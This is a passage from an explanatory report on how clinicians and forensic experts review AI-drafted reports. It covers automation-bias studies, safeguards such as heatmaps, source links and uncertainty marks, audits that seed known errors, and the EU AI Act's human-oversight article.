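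A recorded first read could reduce the pressure, because it shows that the expert formed a view before seeing the AI's. But it may protect only experts who keep their first answer. Nobody has asked mock jurors about a radiologist who wrote "possible bleed", read an AI draft that found nothing, and then signed a normal report. That record would probably look worse than no record at all. Departments should ask experts to write down why they changed their minds, because otherwise experts may learn to keep their first impressions vague.

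As another remedy, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. A shield that covered doctors who followed incorrect AI output, but not those who overruled correct output, would make accepting the draft even safer for the doctor.

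## Explanations, source links and training as safeguards

Many experts will open the draft first, because examining the full case beforehand uses up much of the time the draft saves. A department can make the draft easier to check by having the software explain its conclusions, link each sentence to its source or mark doubtful sentences. It can also train the experts, reward accurate work or tell them how their cases turned out. Most experiments on these safeguards used diagnoses, image categories or numbers instead of drafted reports, so they provide only indirect evidence about such reports.

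### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let the reviewer judge how the AI reached its answer as well as the answer. In imaging, the explanation is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the model. If the AI flags a mammogram as suspicious but the heatmap is brightest over a fold of skin, the radiologist has good reason to reject the result.

Regulatory guidance was already calling for explanations as a protection against model errors when Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they showed nine written cases to 572 clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states. The clinicians diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly without AI. A normal model with heatmaps as explanations raised their accuracy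 by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them.

The difference of about two points between those last figures could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse with heatmaps to about 7 points better. A modest benefit is possible, but the heatmaps did not undo most of the damage.

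A newer mammography study, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, European Radiology, 2026), had a much more encouraging result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with an AI's category for how suspicious each image was, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one step, a change large enough to matter without looking absurd.

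AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding on these altered cases, they followed its wrong advice in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. Reading the image first gave them little protection, since they still gave up a correct answer in 33.9% of decisions without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

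The least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled, and heatmaps helped them most. When they saw the AI's category first, they followed 41.7% of wrong advice without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. For the most experienced, the share fell from 30.0% to about 17%. Each experience group contained only two radiologists, so one unusual reader could account for much of the difference.

The overall effect may also be smaller than these percentages suggest. In the researchers' adjusted analysis, heatmaps multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by 0.56, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%. The radiologists also always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same mammograms.

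Another problem is that the researchers created the errors by changing the AI's category by hand, so the heatmap may still have reflected the model's original analysis. If they raised the category when the model had found nothing suspicious, a careful radiologist could notice that the heatmap did not fit. When a model itself mistakes a harmless lump for a cancer, the heatmap will probably highlight the lump and so support the mistake. This could be one reason why heatmaps worked better here than in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Another is that breast radiologists know what a heatmap on a mammogram should show, whereas most of the clinicians in the earlier study were not imaging specialists.

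Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* similarly distinguishes between users. An expert can test an explanation against what they already know, but someone with less experience may treat the explanation itself as evidence. The greater benefit for junior breast radiologists seems to contradict this, although even a junior radiologist is an expert compared with a patient. A trainee checking a forensic draft outside their specialty might be more like the patient.

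Language models can also produce written explanations, which are riskier. Suppose the draft for the man who fell from the ladder adds a reason to its conclusion about the liver: "The margins are ill-defined and there is a history of trauma, which favours a bruise over a tumour." The reason gives the radiologist something specific to check, the margins, but it comes from the same system as the conclusion and may be no more reliable. It may also not reflect how the model reached that conclusion.

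Pesapane told AuntMinnieEurope that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive". He was speaking of AI advice in general, and the explanations in his own study had the opposite effect. A fluent written explanation could still make an error more persuasive. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Spitzer and colleagues in which misleading explanations lowered people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

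A department that wants explanations should ask for ones the expert can check against the evidence. For example, "Ill-defined margins, image 84" is useful because the radiologist can open image 84 and check the margins, whereas "Appearances are typical" only repeats the conclusion.

### Links from each sentence to its source

A source link opens the evidence for the reviewer. Clicking a sentence in a discharge summary might open the chart entry it came from, and clicking a finding in a CT report might open the relevant image with the spot marked.

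The main advantage of source links is that they make checking faster. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a summary contains 40 claims and finding the entry behind each one takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take 20 minutes, which few doctors on a busy ward have. If links cut this to 5 seconds per claim, the check would take a little over 3 minutes, and doctors who would otherwise skip it might do it.

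Links should help most with substitutions, which clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial often missed. "Discharged on amoxicillin" looks fine on its own, but the link takes the doctor to the words "D/C amox", which could also mean that amoxicillin was discontinued. Links should also help doctors spot additions, because an invented X-ray has no entry to link to. If the software links to an unrelated entry, a doctor who opens it will see that it does not support the sentence.

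A link only shows where a claim is supposed to have come from. The draft may misstate the linked entry, or the entry may itself be wrong, as when doctors have copied an outdated allergy from note to note for years. Reviewers may also trust a claim because it has a link, without opening it.

In an imaging report, source links work better for findings that are present than for those that are absent. A link can point to an image that shows a nodule, but no single image can confirm the statement "No free air in the abdomen."

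Source links cannot reveal omissions, because they are attached only to sentences that appear in the draft. If the draft omits a pending blood test, every sentence in it can link to the correct source and the doctor will still not learn about the test. Checking 40 correct links might even make the draft seem more complete than it is.

The software could also show the doctor which chart entries the summary doesn't cite. This resembles the fact-by-fact search that worked best for Fox and colleagues' AI checkers. But most of a chart does not belong in the summary. If a chart has 300 entries and the summary cites 60, the doctor would have to look through 240 to find the one or two that should have been included. Showing only uncited test results, medication changes and new diagnoses would be more practical, but it would miss anything outside those categories.

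The study of default judgments offers some indirect support for source links, because its AI assistant cited the relevant passages. But the gains in speed and accuracy may have come from the assistant's answers rather than its citations. Researchers could test links directly on clinical text by planting errors in drafts and giving links to only half of the clinicians who review them. They should count substitutions and omissions separately, because clinicians with links could catch more substitutions but fewer omissions.

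### Marks for uncertainty

Source links make each check quicker, while uncertainty marks help reviewers decide what to check. Dratsch led the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists. In 2023, according to RSNA, he suggested showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu have since found no measurable gain from telling physicians that they were fully responsible.

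The trial by Qazi and colleagues is the most relevant test of marking AI output. Physicians who saw a traffic-light signal and ChatGPT's benchmark score alongside its recommendations reasoned better than those who saw the recommendations alone. All 72 physicians had already been trained in AI, so the marks seem to have added something that training had not provided.

Half of the cases in that trial contained a deliberate error. Marks would probably be less informative in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 88% of the red lights indicate a real error, but if only 8% are wrong, 38% do. Reviewers who see too many false alarms may stop paying attention to the colour.

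Marking a sentence as reliable may be more dangerous than marking it with a false warning, because it gives the reviewer a reason to skip a check. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment, people spent less time on a statement when the AI's confidence in it was high. How much this matters depends on the share of errors that the marks cover. Suppose experts catch 65% of errors in drafts without marks, and 90% of errors in marked sentences.

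| Share of errors that carry a mark | Lowest catch rate in unmarked sentences at which the marks still help |
|---|---|
| 60% | 28% |
| 30% | 54% |

If the marks are good, experts can become much less careful elsewhere and still catch more errors overall, but poor marks leave much less room for this. Like links, marks must attach to a sentence, so they don't help with a finding that the draft leaves out. A mark on a whole section, such as "low confidence: spine", could help with that if the software can detect that it read the spine badly.

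### Demanding more of the reviewer

A department could require more from reviewers instead of adding information to the draft. Beck and colleagues tested two such requirements in a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. The participants were crowdworkers, not clinicians or forensic experts.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves to control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong statement.

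Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a statement. They rejected fewer statements than the others, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct statements. These effects roughly cancelled out, and they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other group. An analysis that adjusted for the participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy.

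Missing an error in a medical report is usually more serious than needlessly rewording a correct sentence. Rewording usually takes a few seconds, whereas leaving "no fracture" in the report of a patient with a broken vertebra can lead to paralysis. A safeguard that prevents some needless rewording but causes an equal number of missed errors could therefore do harm even though overall accuracy stays the same.

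The result is also relevant to ordinary editing, where the extra task is already part of the job. A radiologist who doubts the words "probable bruise" has to write something better as well as reject them. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge the AI's answers and others correct the ones they reject. In a hospital, the radiologist could have a button that flags a sentence and blocks signing until a colleague, or the same radiologist later in the day, has resolved the query. The experiment did not test such an arrangement, and it would delay some reports.

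The second demand was for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It was small and most people could not win it, so the result is weak evidence about larger rewards. But the participants may already have been doing their best, in which case no reward would have helped.

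The types of error participants missed support the same conclusion. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. On one table, the AI's answer was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Taking more care does not help people apply rules they do not know. A hospital that has less specialised staff check drafts should expect the same problem.

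Beck and colleagues also made the first three statements either all correct or all wrong, but this had no effect on how well participants checked the other seven. Showing reviewers a few bad drafts on their first day may therefore not keep them alert. However, ten tables are far too few to produce the complacency that might follow hundreds of correct drafts, so the experiment does not show that a system's record is unimportant.

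Attitudes to AI were more strongly linked to performance. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain their results, and choosing sceptics as reviewers might not help. A later experiment with 105 physicians found no significant link between their attitudes to AI and how far they followed it.

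### Training and warnings

Training is probably the easiest safeguard for hospitals to adopt, since it requires no change to the software. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The physicians had received 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Trust or Verify?*, which Akhtar (2025) registered before the trial began, specified that every doctor would complete a training programme before taking part.

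The 44 physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Although the physicians did not have to look at the AI's answer, those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unchanged recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each of those cases.

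The trial shows that wrong advice still affected these physicians after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training helped, because everyone had it, and untrained physicians might have lost 40 points instead of 28. To measure the benefit, researchers could train half of a group before the test and the other half afterwards, and give everyone the same mixture of correct and wrong advice. This would cost little more than the original trial.

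Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to expect only modest benefits from training. But general courses on AI may be the wrong kind of training. Knowing that language models invent things isn't enough to identify which of 40 sentences is invented. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the mammography researchers recommend more specific training that teaches the common ways in which the AI fails and discusses cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. They would start in fellowship and early-career teaching instead of waiting until the software is in use.

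For discharge summaries, such a course might be one afternoon with 20 old drafts from the hospital's own system. Doctors would correct the drafts, then see which errors they had missed and where in the chart the right answer was. They might learn, for example, that the system often expands "D/C" wrongly. Advice to check abbreviations is easier to follow than advice to be vigilant. However, the course would go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model, and none of these trials tested one like it.

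A general warning costs even less than training but has the same weakness. It applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help reviewers choose what to check. It can also make them rely too little on the model, as may have happened with the readers of AI-completed templates. The traffic light has an advantage over a general warning because it varies from case to case.

### Learning from outcomes

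Experts might not need these safeguards if they could learn from experience which drafts to distrust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn that an AI is wrong from seeing their patients' outcomes. They recruited participants through an online platform, and the final samples of their two experiments totaled 223 self-reported physicians.

The physicians imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

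| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Patients labelled "high" who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| Patients labelled "low" who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness in "high" patients, from 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness in "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
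| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high" and judged it more effective in them, despite seeing 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

The physicians' own decisions made the labels hard to disprove. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, which left only about three untreated for comparison. The physician also treated about 17 of the 30 "low" patients. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the "high" patients and about 14 of the "low" patients would recover. The "high" group recovered more often, but only because more of them had received the drug.

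If an AI draft describes a shadow in the liver as a probable bruise and the radiologist agrees, the patient may have no further scan for a year. The radiologist hears nothing and counts the draft as correct. If the radiologist had written "possible tumour", a scan or biopsy would soon have shown whether the draft was right. Experts therefore tend to get no feedback on the errors they accept.

The task was artificial, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. Real physicians know more about a patient than a label, and participants might have been more suspicious if the researchers had described the AI as experimental. The AI may not have caused participants to overestimate the useless drug, since people commonly credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. But the labels must have caused the difference between the groups, because nothing else distinguished the patients. In practice, doctors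 find out about outcomes much later and less completely than these participants did, which should make learning harder.

Physicians may be no better at recognising advice that is skewed in a particular direction. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases from neurological intensive care with AI advice attached. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers had deliberately steered the advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2.0% when they had not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

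Physicians still avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, usually without detecting that anyone had tampered with the advice, so this last figure does not mean that 223 physicians accepted everything. They presumably thought the AI had made an ordinary mistake, or decided for reasons of their own. The study has not been peer reviewed. It compares bad advice with good advice, not with physicians working alone, so the 47-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

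An individual expert will struggle to notice a pattern in the AI's errors. A radiologist who sees three drafts in a month that understate a liver lesion cannot tell a tendency from bad luck. If 20 radiologists in a department each corrected three such drafts, pooling their corrections would give 60 examples. The department should also check a random sample of uncorrected drafts against later scans and biopsies, because corrections alone leave out the errors that everyone accepted.

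### Comparing the safeguards

The costs in this table are mostly estimates from how each safeguard works, since few of the experiments measured them.

| Safeguard | Type of error it addresses | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Wrong findings or categories in an image | Pesapane and colleagues found about half as many followed errors; Jabbour and colleagues found no clear protection against a biased model | One more image to interpret, which may support the AI's mistake |
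| Source links | Substitutions and additions, but not omissions | Mostly reasoning, with indirect support from the default-judgment study | Software development, and a few seconds for each link opened |
| Uncertainty marks | False statements that the marking system doubts | Qazi and colleagues found scores 7.6 points higher, with a benchmark figure also on display | Running extra models, false alarms, and less care with unmarked text |
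| Requiring a correction for each rejection | Needless changes | Beck and colleagues found more missed errors and no clear change in accuracy, among crowdworkers | More effort, which discourages rejections |
| Separating judgement from correction | Errors that reviewers leave because fixing them takes work | A suggestion by Beck and colleagues, so far without a test | A second person's time, and some delay |
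| Bonus for accuracy | None demonstrated | Beck and colleagues found no effect from a small bonus | The bonus |
| General AI training | Unclear | Trained physicians in Pakistan still scored about 14 points lower with wrong advice; the trial had no untrained group | 20 hours per physician |
| Feedback on outcomes | Repeated errors in one direction | Vinas and colleagues found that physicians kept following wrong labels despite immediate feedback | Following up patients, including those whose drafts nobody questioned |

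## Measuring whether the review works

A department that adopts any of these safeguards still has to check whether its own experts catch the errors in its drafts. It can't rely on other hospitals' results, because catch rates vary so much with the type of error and the task. It can audit real reports to see which errors get through, and plant known errors in drafts to measure how many its reviewers catch.

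### Records that don't count errors

Most departments already have signatures, edit counts, agreement rates and satisfaction surveys, but none of these measures error detection.

A signature on a report shows only that someone took responsibility for it. Niki Osborne, a human-factors researcher in forensic science, points out in the Promega article that a scientist can approve an AI output without fully understanding it.

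Edit counts can rank reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose one radiologist rewrites a third of a draft to suit her style but leaves "left kidney" where the scan shows the right, and another corrects only that error. The first has the higher count. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians edited most of the drafts but missed most of the wrong abbreviations.

Agreement rates mean little without knowing which drafts were wrong. If 80 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, a perfect reviewer accepts 92% of the drafts unchanged, and a reviewer who catches only half of the errors accepts 96%. A reviewer who corrects 40 of the wrong drafts and needlessly changes 40 correct ones also accepts 92%.

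Reviewers' satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether the review works, since most of the physicians in the patient-message simulation called the drafts trustworthy after sending at least one error. Signing times can reveal some inadequate reviews. A radiologist who signs a two-page CT report after 20 seconds has not looked at the whole scan. But a normal signing time doesn't show that the radiologist found any errors in the draft.

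### Auditing real reports

To count errors, a department has to compare the texts with the evidence:

1. Keep the unedited draft, the expert's first impression if there is one, and the signed report. Store the model version and the time with them.
2. Draw a random sample of signed reports, including those the expert did not change. Add reports written without AI.
3. Have two assessors examine the scan, chart or file and write down what the report should contain, before they read any version of it.
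4. Show them the draft and the signed report in random order, without labels, and have them mark the errors in each.
5. Sort the errors. An error in the draft but not in the signed report is corrected, an error in both is missed, and an error only in the signed report is newly introduced.

Examining the evidence first keeps the assessors from anchoring on the draft. Removing the labels stops them from judging a colleague's text more leniently than an AI's, although they may sometimes recognise the AI's style.

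Suppose assessors find 40 errors in a sample of drafts. The experts corrected 28 of them, missed 12, and introduced another 5 while editing. The catch rate is 70%, but the signed reports contain 17 errors.

A recorded first impression helps to explain the errors:

| First impression | AI draft | Signed report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The expert caught the error |
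| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The expert gave up a correct answer, the clearest sign of automation bias or anchoring |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The case may be hard, and the draft may have discouraged a second look |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The draft helped |
| Right or wrong | Right | Wrong | The expert rejected or damaged a correct draft |

Assessors will not always agree on what counts as an error. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses bone marrow samples, in which experienced specialists can classify the same borderline cell differently. A majority vote hides that disagreement, so Gitau recommends reporting how often the experts agreed. A department could also calculate the catch rate with and without the disputed errors. If the two figures differ greatly, the catch rate reflects differences of opinion as much as how well reviewers check the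 drafts.

Comparing AI-drafted reports with reports written without AI shows whether the drafts have made the service better or worse. In their review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Li and Wang (2026) argue that an evaluation should compare the existing pathway with the same pathway plus AI, including the clinician's interpretation and the decisions that follow. The fairest way is to withhold the draft in a random share of cases. Older reports are easier to use, but the patients, staff and scanners may have changed since they were written.

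Audits take a lot of expert time. If 8% of drafts contain a consequential error, assessors have to examine about 500 reports to find 40 errors. At 20 minutes per report for each of two assessors, that is more than 330 hours. If the drafts improve until only 1% contain such an error, assessors have to examine about 4,000 reports to find 40.

### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Airports have a similar problem because screeners rarely see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

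In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Airports usually add artificial threats to 1% to 4% of bags, and this one added them to 2.9%. The researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the artificial threats were more likely to find the real ones.

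That is encouraging for seeded errors, but the evidence is mixed. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation (0.31) between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

The airport data are also a warning against ranking individuals on a few tests. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 artificial threats for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

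new reliability = *k* × old reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 tests, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. A radiologist who reads 50 drafts a day, 1% of them seeded with errors, would need 200 working days to complete just 100 tests. Reviewing drafts may require more or fewer tests than screening baggage, but a department should probably use seeded errors to judge how it organizes the work, not to discipline individuals.

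### Choosing the errors to plant

The model's own mistakes are the best source of seeded errors. A department can collect them from its audits and recreate them in other drafts. In a discharge summary, a hospital might expand "D/C" wrongly or delete a pending blood test. In a CT report, it might swap left and right or replace a vertebral fracture with "Bones: degenerative change."

Planted errors have to look like real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 34% of the artificial threat images rated contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scene. The share was 8% when the threat was inside a bag and 65% when it lay among loose items in a tray. A draft report would be similarly unrealistic if its findings no longer mentioned a fracture but its conclusion still recommended a spinal brace, so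 whoever plants an error has to change every sentence that depends on it.

To check whether the seeded errors look natural, a department could ask a few experts to pick out the seeded drafts from a pile of drafts with natural errors. If they can, the seeded errors need rewriting. The American aviation authority's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed a similar check, comparing screeners' performance on real and artificial threats and counting false alarms as well as hits and misses. A test of drafts should likewise count how often reviewers change correct statements into wrong ones, since a reviewer could catch every seeded error by distrusting everything.

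The errors should also vary in difficulty. If they are so obvious that everyone catches them, the test can't distinguish a good review arrangement from a poor one. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large image library that represents the items screeners are supposed to find.

Someone other than the supplier and the reviewers should choose the errors, because both would benefit from an easy test. Britain has a precedent in aviation security. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how the company manages the artificial threats and reviews other firms' image libraries for the aviation regulator and the transport ministry.

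### Keeping seeded errors rare

People find fewer targets when targets are rare. Airports counter this by adding artificial threats, which give screeners more to find and regular feedback. But frequent tests make reviewers more alert than usual, which makes it harder for a department to measure its normal catch rate.

How rare seeded errors need to be depends on how many drafts already contain errors. If 8% do, seeding errors in another 1% hardly changes what reviewers experience. But if only 0.5% do, seeding another 1% triples the number of errors they meet, and the measured catch rate will probably be too high. That rate would apply to a service that keeps seeding errors, and might fall if the seeding stopped.

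If 1% of drafts are seeded with an error, a test with 40 errors needs 4,000 drafts. A smaller department can spread the test over several months or use old cases in a copy of its reporting software. Old cases are safe, but reviewers know they are taking a test and may check more carefully than they would on a busy afternoon.

Reviewers should know that the department plants errors, but not when. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the monitoring. A secret programme would also be hard to defend to staff who discovered it after signing a report with a planted error.

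### Stopping a seeded draft

Reviewers who catch 65% of seeded errors would miss 14 of 40 and sign those drafts if nothing stopped them. The software must therefore block every seeded draft at signing, whether or not the reviewer has found the error.

Airport machines did something similar by 2000. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), when a screener missed an artificial threat, the system stopped the conveyor belt and alerted the screener to the miss, with an instruction to search the bag. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners who found an artificial threat had to examine the X-ray again with that threat removed, because the bag could still contain a real threat.

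A seeded draft needs the same second review. After the block, the software should reveal the planted error, restore the model's original wording and return the report to the expert for another review before signing. The original draft may contain errors the model made, and an expert who has just found the planted one may assume the review is finished.

Blocking the signature is not always enough, because a radiologist may phone a surgeon about a finding before signing, or another doctor may open the unsigned text. Live tests should therefore exclude emergencies and hide the seeded draft from everyone except the reviewer. The software should withdraw the draft if the reviewer leaves it open for more than a few minutes. One named person should hold the list of planted errors and confirm each day that none has reached a patient's record. The department should first test the whole procedure on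 invented patients, including a network failure partway through.

Forensic laboratories should plant errors only in closed or invented cases. In a live case, the laboratory may have to disclose its file to the other side, and a planted error in a draft could confuse the court even if the signed report is correct. The expert might also remember the false version when giving evidence.

### What 26 out of 40 can tell a department

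Suppose that a department plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 26, or 65%. With so few errors, luck has a large effect on the result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed catch rate (0.65), *n* is the number of seeded errors (40) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 50% to 78%. The Wilson method also gives sensible results when the catch rate is close to 0% or 100%. If reviewers had caught all 40 errors, the lower limit would be 91%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would put it at 100%, leaving no margin for error.

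The residual-error formula turns this into a number of reports. If 80 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error, and reviewers catch natural errors as often as seeded ones, the remaining errors number:

| Catch rate | Errors left per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
| 50% (lower limit) | 40 |
| 65% (observed) | 28 |
| 78% (upper limit) | 18 |

The break-even rate of 62.5% from the earlier example lies well inside this interval, so the department cannot tell from this test whether its drafts do more good than harm. If the true rate is 65%, the department would need about 1,400 seeded errors to narrow the interval enough to exclude 62.5%, so auditing reports written with and without drafts is a better way to find out.

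Results for each type of error are even less certain. If the 40 errors are split evenly among four types, and reviewers catch seven of the ten omissions, the interval for omissions runs from 40% to 89%. A department that worries most about omissions should plant mostly omissions.

Seeded errors are more useful for comparing two ways of working, such as draft first against a short impression first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 65% and 80%, a department needs about 138 seeded errors in each arm. This assumes that every error is an independent test. In practice, a careful reviewer catches most errors and a careless one misses most, so ten errors given to one person reveal less than ten given to ten people. The required number grows by a factor of:

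1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 to 1. With ten errors each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and each arm needs about 262 errors. At a seeding rate of 1%, the two arms together would take more than 52,000 drafts. Most hospitals would have to share such a test with others, or run it on old cases.

### When to test again

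A catch rate applies only to the reviewers and model tested, so the department should repeat the test when either changes. After a model update, it should start with an audit, because the new version may make mistakes that the old seeded errors don't resemble. Even without an update, the department needs to refresh its collection of seeded errors. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its artificial threats every year.

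New reviewers need their own test, ideally on old cases before they sign live drafts. Results from consultants who have reported scans for 15 years are weak evidence of how well residents, or a locum who has never seen the software, will review drafts.

Higher workload can also lower the catch rate. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners under high workload began to detect fewer artificial threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined faster as the shift went on. Reporting rooms differ from checkpoints, but a department that takes on another hospital's scans should not rely on a catch rate measured when it was less busy. Departments should also seed errors at night and at the ends of shifts.

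An annual test would be sensible even without new software or staff, because complacency can still grow. Osborne lists the gradual weakening of human review among the risks that laboratories have to monitor.

### Results that should stop or narrow the use of drafts

The department should agree on its limits before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain them away. These are suggestions, since no study has established the right thresholds:

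| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reports written from drafts contain clearly more consequential errors than unaided ones | Stop using drafts for that kind of report |
| An expert signs a draft's error that could have killed a patient or led to a wrongful conviction | Suspend similar drafts until the department knows why the expert missed it |
| Reviewers miss most errors of one dangerous type | Leave that part of the draft blank, and say that the AI has not assessed it |
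| Reviewers catch far fewer errors at night | Restrict drafts to the day, or reduce the night workload |
| The interval is too wide to decide | Keep testing, and don't extend drafts to new kinds of report |
| A seeded error gets past the block | Correct the record, tell anyone affected and stop live seeding |

Having the AI draft less of each report will often be better than stopping the drafts altogether. If reviewers reliably correct errors everywhere except in the medication list, the hospital can have a pharmacist or doctor write that list and let the AI draft the rest.

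An audit that finds no dangerous errors gives only limited reassurance. If assessors find none in 300 reports, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law mentions automation bias by name. The official wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much. These people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

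Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded errors. The weak results for warnings and training also suggest that reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen but doesn't control how many drafts a hospital has a radiologist read in a morning.

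Whether a drafting tool counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose:

| Drafting tool | Possible route into the high-risk rules | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging report drafted from a scan | Medical device that needs a third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Discharge summary drafted from a chart | The same route, if the software counts as such a device | 2 August 2028, if covered |
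| Forensic or police report | A law-enforcement use listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027, if covered |

MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, sets two conditions for AI in medical devices to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or itself a device, and the device must need an assessment by an outside body. Software that interprets CT scans is likely to qualify, but a tool that only summarizes a chart is less certain to. The law firm Osborne Clarke argues that even makers of the lowest class of medical software cannot avoid high-risk status by self-certifying, but that is one firm's interpretation.

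Annex III includes law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, but not every tool that a police laboratory uses will fall under it. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, if the company documents its reasoning. The European Commission published practical examples in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Hospitals and laboratories should ask the supplier in writing how it classifies its product, and why.

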